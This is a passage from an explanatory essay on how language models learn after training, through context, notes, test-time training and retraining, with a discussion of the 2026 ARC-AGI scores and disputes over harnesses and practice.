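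The arguments about imitation and small improvements apply to any learners that meet their assumptions, but the experimental results are harder to extend to models. Students with a mistaken theory of the wheel explored fewer designs. A model that has absorbed mistaken theories from its training text might do the same, but somebody would have to test this. The explorers' failures also partly reflect human limits, since a stranded sailor has one body and a few months to live. The copies that Patel imagined would pool what each had learned, so they would be more like a population and might accumulate improvements as one does.

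Researchers could test the two accounts on AI more directly by training a model only on text from before some discovery. They could then give it the means to run experiments and see whether it made the discovery. If it did, they could vary the amount of training text to find out how much the inherited knowledge had helped.

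## How does a trained language model learn something new, and does it keep it?

A model that made a discovery in such an experiment would also need a way to keep it after the session ended. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, most current AI systems don't have continual learning built in.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives an AI agent, a language model with a harness that lets it operate software, a month to learn the company's stock-control program. A former employee wrote the program in the 1990s and left no manual. It rejects some returns with the message "error 17". It also counts a set of six chairs as one item in the Leeds warehouse but as six items everywhere else. Two clerks know most of these quirks but have never written them down. The agent could learn the program in five ways.

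| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The text in the context | Until the session ends | Processing the text again in every session |
| Step-by-step reasoning and search | The context, to which the model adds its own working | Until the session ends | More computation and time for each task |
| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Space in the context, and missed or outdated notes |
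| Test-time training | Some of the weights, during use | For the session, or longer if the provider saves them | Extra computation and separate weights for each user |
| Retraining | The weights, between sessions | Until further training alters them | Preparing data, training, and damage to earlier abilities |

### Learning within a session

On the first morning, a clerk pastes three completed returns from Leeds into the context. Each shows a set of chairs with a quantity of 1, and the agent enters a fourth set the same way, without any change to its weights. As the network processes each token, which is a word or a piece of one, it computes temporary numbers called activations. It can combine these with the activations of earlier tokens, including those in the clerk's examples, and the weights determine how it does so. The model's training text contained many forms, lists and repeated patterns,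 so its weights already hold a general method of continuing a pattern, which in-context learning applies to the chairs in Leeds.

Contexts have become very large. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes 128,000 tokens as about as long as a 300-page book, and some models accept a million or more. But a long context takes up memory on the provider's chips, and the agent loses the Leeds rule when the session ends.

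That afternoon the agent gets error 17, which none of the examples covers. It writes out possible causes, such as a mistyped item number, a closed customer account or a missing shelf reservation, and tries to rule out each one in a test copy of the program. It figures out, without being told, that the program accepts a return only after someone has reserved a shelf for it.

Writing out the steps helps because one pass through the network performs a fixed number of operations. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can build on the result. Search generates many possible solutions and keeps one that passes a check. Both methods use more computation, and what they produce is lost when the context ends. If finding the cause of error 17 takes 20,000 tokens and the agent starts afresh on each of 22 working days, it will use 440,000 tokens to find the same cause.

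### Notes and retrieval

A one-line note would save most of those tokens. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends this approach, recommends that a model finish each task by writing a short set of notes, which the harness puts into every later session, and longer documentation, which stays on disk until the model looks something up. The agent might write in its notes that error 17 means nobody has reserved a shelf, and explain in the documentation how it found this out. It can also store small programs of its own with the documentation.

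The essay estimates how long the notes could go on growing. It assumes a context of a million tokens, of which the current task needs half, and ten tasks a day that each add 1,000 tokens of notes:

(1,000,000 − 500,000) / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

This would comfortably cover the month at the wholesaler. The numbers are invented, and the essay describes them as pessimistic because most notes could point to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

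Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out which information came from this session and which was already in its weights, then predict what a fresh copy of itself would need. ChatGPT's early memory feature saved many irrelevant facts. The essay also reports that Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a note about apples in unrelated conversations.

Notes also go out of date. If a clerk fixes the Leeds count on day 20, the agent may keep following its old note until somebody notices that the stock is wrong. Documentation helps only if the agent finds the right page. A commenter on the essay describes a method in which the model keeps a long text outside its context and writes short programs to search it. With GPT-5, this improved results on long texts at a similar median cost but took several times as long.

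### Weights that change during use

Test-time training adjusts part of the network while the system is working. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an example from Google Research called Titans, which adds a small memory network to a language model. The memory network learns to link pieces of the incoming text. When it gets a link badly wrong, the system adjusts the memory network's weights by a small step, as in ordinary training, and lets older links fade to make room. The wholesaler's agent would change these weights most when it first met the Leeds rule and hardly at all the tenth time. Before release, the developers train the whole model to make its memory network good at this kind of learning, so the skill of deciding what to store is already stored in the model.

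After some training for the test, Titans correctly answered more than 90 per cent of questions that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens. Its successor, Hope, has several memory networks that update at different speeds, and it did as well with ten million tokens. The researchers also added Hope's memory to an existing language model with 8 billion weights and taught it two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang. A model that learned only from its context largely lost the first language after being taught the second. With memory networks updating at three speeds, the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

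These were small systems. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Scaling them up would also create a problem for providers, who save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. They can't do this as easily if each user's weights are different.

### Retraining and forgetting

At the end of the month, the wholesaler could have a developer train the model on records of its work. Ten tasks a day would give 220 records. *Prosaic Continual Learning* calls a month's records a tiny amount of data for training, which might bring out something the model already knows but would not reliably teach it new things.

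Retraining can also damage abilities the model already had. *CapTrack* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier knowledge during training on new data. It happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on the 220 records doesn't penalise the model for getting worse at French.

Researchers first described this kind of forgetting in the late 1980s, in small networks that could lose almost all of their ability at an old task when trained on a new one. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on retraining large models, sudden collapse is rare in these models. Instead, particular abilities decline slowly, which is harder to detect. *CapTrack* adds that most studies have focused on factual knowledge and hardly examined how retraining changes a model's behaviour towards its users. For example, a retrained model could still recall its old facts but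 have become worse at following instructions.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) sets out the usual measures. Let *a*(*k*, *i*) be the score on task *i* after the model has trained on task *k*, and let *T* be the number of tasks. The forgetting rate is

*F* = [Σ max (*a*(*k*, *i*) − *a*(*T*, *i*))] / (*T* − 1),

where the sum covers every task except the last, and the maximum is over the scores from when the model learned the task until just before the final round of training. In other words, *F* is the average drop from a task's best earlier score to its final one. Suppose the wholesaler's model learns to handle returns, then transfers between warehouses, then invoices.

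| Tested on | After learning returns | After learning transfers | After learning invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Transfers | | 85% | 80% |
| Invoices | | | 88% |

The score on returns fell 30 percentage points from its best and the score on transfers fell 5, so the forgetting rate, which is the average drop, is 17.5 points. The final average of 76 per cent seems respectable but doesn't show how far the returns score fell.

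A model can also avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, therefore recommends tracking performance on new and old tasks together, and giving competing methods the same sequence of tasks and the same storage. On LIBERO, a set of robot tasks, simply retraining a model on each task in turn sometimes led to better results on new tasks than methods designed to prevent forgetting, but the model retained less of what it had learned before.

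*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026) measured forgetting with invented facts that no model could have seen in training. The experimenters trained a Qwen3 model on 20 of these facts, one at a time, merging each change into its weights before training on the next. The final model correctly answered only 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts when they taught every fact by repeating statements of it, but 46 per cent when they used varied examples. Retention depended on the kind of data in the later rounds, whichever training method they used. Forgotten facts still left traces in the probabilities that the model gave to possible answers.

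Even 46 per cent would be a poor result for an employee who had learned 20 things. The experiment tested isolated facts, and a model might retain a skill such as processing returns better or worse. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) tests separately whether a model can learn a narrow new skill without losing broad ones and whether it can absorb facts that its training text didn't contain. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own outputs, such as those it produced with helpful material in its context.

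*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tries to reduce forgetting by moving knowledge from short-term to long-term memory in a separate phase. As Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains, the model holds new information in quickly changing memory while it is "awake". It then stops taking input and trains some previously unused weights to reproduce the contents of its short-term memory, so that the new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old. Afterwards it generates practice examples that mix different subjects, filters them and trains on the best. When the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn, its performance on the earlier ones hardly dropped, whereas ordinary retraining and in-context learning both led to forgetting. The result is encouraging, but learning a few languages in succession is a much easier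 test than years of varied work.

If the wholesaler's agent does well on day 30, the wholesaler may want to know where the skill is stored. *Physical AI* suggests removing one thing at a time. The wholesaler could clear the context, then delete the notes, then restore the original weights, checking after each step whether the agent still understands error 17.

### From slow reasoning to fast skill

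Training can also make a model better at figuring things out later. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, favours both good answers and the working that led to them. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 problems with different answers. The answer to one problem rarely helps with another, but checking a result or abandoning a hopeless approach helps with thousands of them, so training repeatedly strengthens those habits. The wholesaler's agent, which tested the possible causes of error 17 one by one, may have learned to do this by practising on faulty software.

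Such a habit is a stored skill that helps a model acquire others, and note-taking could become one too. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a training scheme in which a model writes notes after a task and a fresh copy then uses them to attempt further tasks. The copy's score counts towards the reward for writing the notes, minus a penalty for their length. Some of the further tasks are unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. The essay presents this as an untested idea.

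Google DeepMind's Go programs turned slow reasoning into fast skill. AlphaGo's neural network first learned from records of expert human games to suggest plausible moves almost instantly. A search procedure then looked several moves ahead from those suggestions and usually found better moves than the network did alone. AlphaGo's developers also trained it on games it played against itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, used no human games and trained the network directly to predict which moves the search would select. The improved network gave the next search better suggestions, and that search found even better moves for the network to learn from.

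Developers can do something similar with language models. A model solves problems by long reasoning, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the developers train the model on the rest. They could take the agent's successful returns, leave out its reasoning about error 17, and train the model on what remains. The model would then know to reserve a shelf straight away, without having to figure that out.

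This works only as well as the checker does. The rules of Go determine who won, but the stock-control program shows only whether it accepts an entry. If the agent enters one set of chairs at Leeds as six, the program will accept that, and the same loop would then train the mistake into the weights, where it would be harder to find than in a note.

### Can a model learn continual learning by imitation?

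Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that no amount of training on human writing can teach a model to learn continually the way people do.

Byrnes has a demanding idea of continual learning. His examples are the human brain, AlphaZero, and the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Each has a rule for choosing the next action and another for permanently changing its weights so that later actions are better. Such a system can start with no skill, become an expert, and discover strategies nobody has shown it. Byrnes doesn't think better notes would achieve this, because no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between.

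Byrnes then imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the moves of a deep Q-network as it learns the game Breakout over a million steps. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. It may well copy a beginner or an expert, but Byrnes says it would not go on improving over the next ten million moves or find strategies that its teacher had not yet found. The deep Q-network improved because a program kept changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations.

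An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a learning algorithm, because it could consider every possible program and eventually find the one its teacher was running. A real transformer can only imitate the algorithm as well as a transformer with fixed weights can. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run those steps. But a system that does this is running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

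Byrnes intended this as a narrow point. He didn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or can't lead to superintelligence. He accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of learning steps, and he expects somebody to invent a system that really learns continually, with code that changes its weights. He also left open how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. In the comments, however, he went further and denied that reinforcement learning could teach a model with fixed weights to learn continually.

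Several commenters thought the real obstacle was the transformer. One argued that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out at most about as many learning steps in a pass as it has layers, whether it is trained by imitation or another method. A network that carries a large memory from one step to the next might do better. Another commenter tried this on a small scale by training such a network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between options with uncertain rewards. The training examples were 50 steps long, and the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that imitating a learner is possible in principle, but the rule only has to track a count and an average for each option, while a deep Q-network changes a whole network of weights.

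The best objection was that a model could write down a good explanation of a new idea and build on it in later passes, so the number of layers would no longer limit how many steps it could take. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text, then put textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model won't be able to extend the subject or answer hard questions about it. He argues that nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, and that each pass would have to start again from ideas already in the weights. He thinks the model's own notes would help it no more than the textbooks do.

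His critic answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, notice when one wasn't working, and try another. The process might be very inefficient, but so was human progress in mathematics. The critic agreed that current models would fail the test and disagreed only about whether larger ones would. Nobody has run the test, which would be expensive because it requires training a new model on carefully filtered text.

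Another objection was that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to rule out models that could do eight hours of a programmer's work, which usually includes learning one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes denies that a model has to learn anything to do this. He says a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such work just by combining what they already knew. If so, this success is evidence of how much a model can do with a large stock of skills. But his reply also makes his view hard to refute, since one can describe almost any success as a new combination of old knowledge.

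Unlike linear algebra, most of what the wholesaler's agent has to learn builds on familiar ideas. It already knows about shelves, reservations and sets of chairs, and only has to learn how this program treats them. The agent could therefore get through its month with notes, even if Byrnes is right about whole new fields of knowledge.

### Is learning on the job the bottleneck?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever about his fast learner, thinks most jobs need more than that. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he reported spending over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him, but they never improved. His human editors became extremely good by noticing what worked with the audience and correcting many small mistakes.

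Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by letter. A student tries once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without ever having touched the instrument. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. But Patel found that models did improve *within* a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one were good, but it lost this sense of his style when the session ended. Automatic summaries didn't solve the problem. The programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

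Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, replied below the post that AI learning differs from human learning in degree. He said people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. In his view, AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need more experience for each improvement, but they are improving on both counts. He thought a little retraining would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that the models' other weaknesses mattered more in programming. Another commenter expected flexible learning by the end of 2028, because AI would be speeding up AI research by then.

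Patel returned to the subject in February 2026 in an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei said that models might not need to learn on the job, because training already gives them far broader knowledge than any person has, and they can also learn in context. He described in-context learning as like human learning at work, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that training and in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. He added that unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code.

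Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code serves as a written memory of the work. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if a model can read the code and then do what takes a new employee six months to learn, everything the employee learned must have been available in the context. That is a good answer for programming, but not for jobs where nobody has written the important things down. Patel's evidence is one person's experience with the models of 2025, while Amodei's comes from a company that sells such models. Neither cited a test comparing an AI with a new employee over several months.

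*Prosaic Continual Learning* agrees with Amodei and adds that when a company replaces its model with a newer one, the new model can inherit the old one's notes, then shorten and improve them. The essay concedes that under this approach a model's intelligence increases only when the next version arrives. But it argues that adults don't become more intelligent either; they keep accumulating knowledge, which a large enough context could hold.

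The saxophone is the hardest case for this plan, because playing it depends on breath and fingers in ways people can't put into words. Stock control is among the easiest. An editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy is in between, and a long record of past edits might convey much of it even if no written rule could.

### What deployed systems do

By late 2026, most deployed systems still relied on text stored outside the model to keep what they learned. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists the usual methods. Claude and ChatGPT can summarise a user's conversations and add the summary to later ones. Programming agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session, and when their context fills up, they compress hours of work into a few thousand tokens. Some developers also train models to manage their own context, for example by opening a separate branch for part of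 a task and keeping only a short summary of the result. The essay found no leading model that stored what it learned from users in its weights as it worked.

Some companies regularly retrain models on feedback from work. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a start-up, raised $45 million for a service that does this. A customer chooses a model whose weights are public and connects the service to its work software, which collects data on how well the model performs. The service then retrains the model automatically on that data. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, uses it to teach models the finer points of analysing contracts. Trajectory's founders compare a standard model to a very clever graduate student in a first job, and say that the economy values someone with 30 years of experience more. They also insist that people stay in control of the training. The list of customers shows demand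 for such retraining, but not how much the models improve or what they forget.

Google researchers published a blog post about the sleep method in October 2026. The post described research and didn't announce a product. Search Engine Journal stressed that people set the training rules and the model's design stays fixed, so the model isn't rewriting itself without supervision. If Google adopted the method, its models' knowledge would no longer stop at a fixed date, and people outside the company might not be able to tell when that knowledge had changed.

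## What do tests on unfamiliar tasks show?

An AI agent learning an old stock-control program gets a lot of help from what it already knows about shelves and returns. Testing how well it learns without such help requires tasks for which stored knowledge is nearly useless. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this purpose in 2019. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has released two more versions. By November 2026 the best AI systems had almost perfect scores on all three. It is less clear how much of this success came from figuring things out during the test, because developers could have trained their models on similar tasks beforehand.

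### From grids to games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each with up to 30 rows and 30 columns. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might turn every shape with a hole in it red. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that the puzzles require only "core knowledge" that people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching, such as an understanding of objects. A puzzle written in English, by contrast, would favour anyone, human or machine, who had learned a lot of English.

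Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary statistical learning. These precautions kept the test difficult for AI until 2024, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5 per cent. The first language models to do well were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which worked through each puzzle step by step before answering. Models that answered without reasoning first still did badly in March 2026.

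ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The winning team in that year's competition scored 24 per cent with a small model of 4 billion weights, which it had trained on artificially generated puzzles.

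ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The foundation wanted to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution.

For example, in a game where the player controls a coloured block, exploration means pressing each key to see what moves. Modelling means working out that the block slides until it hits a wall and turns when it touches a yellow square. To set a goal, the player might notice an outline of the same shape and guess that the aim is to fit the block into it. Planning and execution mean choosing the moves that will get it there and changing them if the block stops early.

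The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random could win more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed some luck on the first level. They also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

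Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps another 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competitions. These 110 games are harder than the public ones and designed to be different from them, so that practising on the public games won't help much.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI by how many actions it needs to complete each level on its first attempt at the game. In the April 2026 version of the foundation's paper, the score for a level is

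*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI uses 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it uses 100, it scores 1 per cent. In practice the second AI would probably get nothing, because official runs stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as the median human. The paper's text limits the score for a level to 115 per cent, but the formula squares 1.15 and so allows about 132. This matters little, because the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

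Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An AI that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline, then gets stuck, scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An AI that completes all five but always uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. The overall result is the average across games, so a score of 40 per cent doesn't mean that an AI completed 40 per cent of the games.

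To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and took the median number of actions used by those who completed each level. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. The average can be this low because the baseline leaves out people who failed the level, and because squaring penalises slow players heavily.

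### Scores in 2026

The table shows how quickly the best scores rose. For models released up to July, ARC Prize used a minimal harness, the kind it now calls Standard.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
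| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100% |

The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. For GPT-6 it lists the Provider Adapter score, so the other recent scores may also come from harnesses of that kind.

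The rise was sudden as well as fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after the test, scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Some models released in the autumn still did badly, despite doing well on the older puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0, 57.5 and 0.42 on the same three tests.

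These models can evidently infer a rule from examples prepared for them, but can't yet discover one by acting. Developers have also had much longer to train models on the older puzzles, whose format has been public since 2019. Either explanation would make a high score on the grids weaker evidence of a general ability to learn.

The ARC Prize 2026 competitions are separate and offer $2 million in prizes. Entrants have to publish their code and work within strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize has awarded the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, worth $37,500.

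### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The harness dispute began in July, when OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model writes private reasoning before each visible reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the replies but discarded the reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

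OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised the conversation when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the new score with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 earned its score on hidden games, which are harder. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. Chollet nevertheless accepted much of the complaint. He considers a setting fair if its makers didn't develop it for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use it. A harness made for the test, or one containing knowledge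 of its format, is still not allowed.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

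A sceptic would say that 62.7 per cent is Astra's own score and that OpenAI's software supplied the rest. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, where the model has to decide what is worth writing down. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the games came out, listed memory among the abilities they would require. If choosing what to remember is part of learning, Astra was not especially good at that part.

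But human players don't have to write down their thoughts after every move to avoid losing them. The Provider Adapter similarly lets a model keep its thoughts between moves. It contains no information about the games, such as what a key does or how to win, so the model can only remember what it found out about them by playing. The settings also don't make every model successful. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help and reached only 38.3 per cent on the easier public games.

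The adapter score is therefore better evidence of whether an AI system can figure out an unfamiliar game. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them get the same help. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September. Many reports, including TNW's first article, instead compared 7.8 with 99.9, which came from a different harness, and so credited the new model with the effect of the harness.

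The adapter raised the score from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent even with no reasoning effort, though there should be little private reasoning to preserve at that setting. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter manages the conversation. A good record of what has happened may matter more in these games than long thought about each move.

Both harnesses help a model remember things within one game. The test doesn't measure whether the model would still know how to play a week later.

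### Fewer moves than the median player

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even once they could finish the games. Instead, a leading model that has figured out how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

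Astra's notes help explain how it played these games. For one game with parts that lengthen, shorten and rotate, it invented a compact notation for the position of each control and the length of each part. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan for moving the parts with colour numbers 8 and 10. In another game, it noted the turn, its own position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. These notes are models of the games in the ordinary scientific sense, because Astra could use them to predict what a move would do before making it.

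ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle fights, track moving patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. These results describe the model and its tools together, while the human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

Comparing action counts favours the AI in some respects. Reasoning between moves isn't counted, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a model can examine many possibilities before acting. The human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned a $5 bonus for each game they finished, no matter how many actions they used. People would probably have used fewer actions if they had had unlimited time and been rewarded for using fewer.

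At maximum effort, Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a human tester. The run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while a tester cost about $13 a game, or $18 with the bonus. Most of a tester's fee pays for time rather than thought, though, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity needed to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Astra needed less experience of each game than people did, which is what Chollet wanted to measure, but it spent far more on computation.

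### Had the models practised?

A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may be able to solve most new ones with methods it has already learned. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The foundation didn't mention ARC in its instructions or explain which colour each number stood for, but Gemini's reasoning used ARC's colour code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

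Gemini had therefore almost certainly been trained on ARC material. This doesn't show that its training included the answers, because the test puzzles are private and a model could learn the colours from the public ones. A greater concern is that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few kinds of rule would still be new to the model. Its score would then mostly reflect stored skill, although the test was designed to measure the ability to solve puzzles without it.

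The same method could work for games, since a game program reports when a player has won a level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and that targeted training is a plausible reason for its jump to 30 per cent. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, but ARC Prize attributes it to better logical reasoning.

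Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, is a partial check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of Alberto's newsletter. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game built from common elements before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

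When the model stated the rules before its first move, it was recognizing the game, because it had not yet had a chance to find anything out. Ning says the results are consistent with the model having been trained on this type of game, though they don't show what data Anthropic used. The results are for Opus 5, and Astra's much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 may have a different explanation.

People can also put their own knowledge of the games into a harness. Before releasing the test, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while they had access to only three games, then tried the harnesses on all the public games. In a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without help and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that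 such harnesses don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen.

The example doesn't fit that conclusion well, because TR87 wasn't one of the three games the builders had. Their harness, which let the model use short programs to search its record of past moves, helped with TR87 but not with BP35. The example does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and enter moves well enough to win, so its score of zero without help must have had some other cause.

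Even a well-practised model would have to work out the hidden games, unless they leaked. It might start with good habits, such as testing one key at a time, and knowledge of many rules that games tend to have. Adults who have played video games have some of these habits and knowledge too. Chollet's formula would lower a player's score for such prior knowledge, but ARC-AGI-3 only counts moves. A result of 99.9 per cent therefore shows that Astra can master new games of this kind very efficiently, but not how much practice made that possible.

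### Beyond small games

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its main reason is that the games are small and well-defined. Each has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, whereas real work is often open-ended and unpredictable. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the 55 games cover very few of those skills. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves.

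The ARC Prize Foundation made a bolder claim when AI was failing its tests. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That argument was reasonable, since a system that can't learn simple games as people do can't learn everything people can. The gap has since closed, so the argument no longer applies, but success at one kind of learning doesn't prove success at all the others.

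OpenAI's definition of general intelligence concerns economically valuable work, so results on the games don't show whether a system meets it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from a range of occupations.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to real work. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for AI systems to break into. AISI had planted a route for an attacker in each of its earlier tests, but not in this one, so a model had to find an unplanned weakness. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

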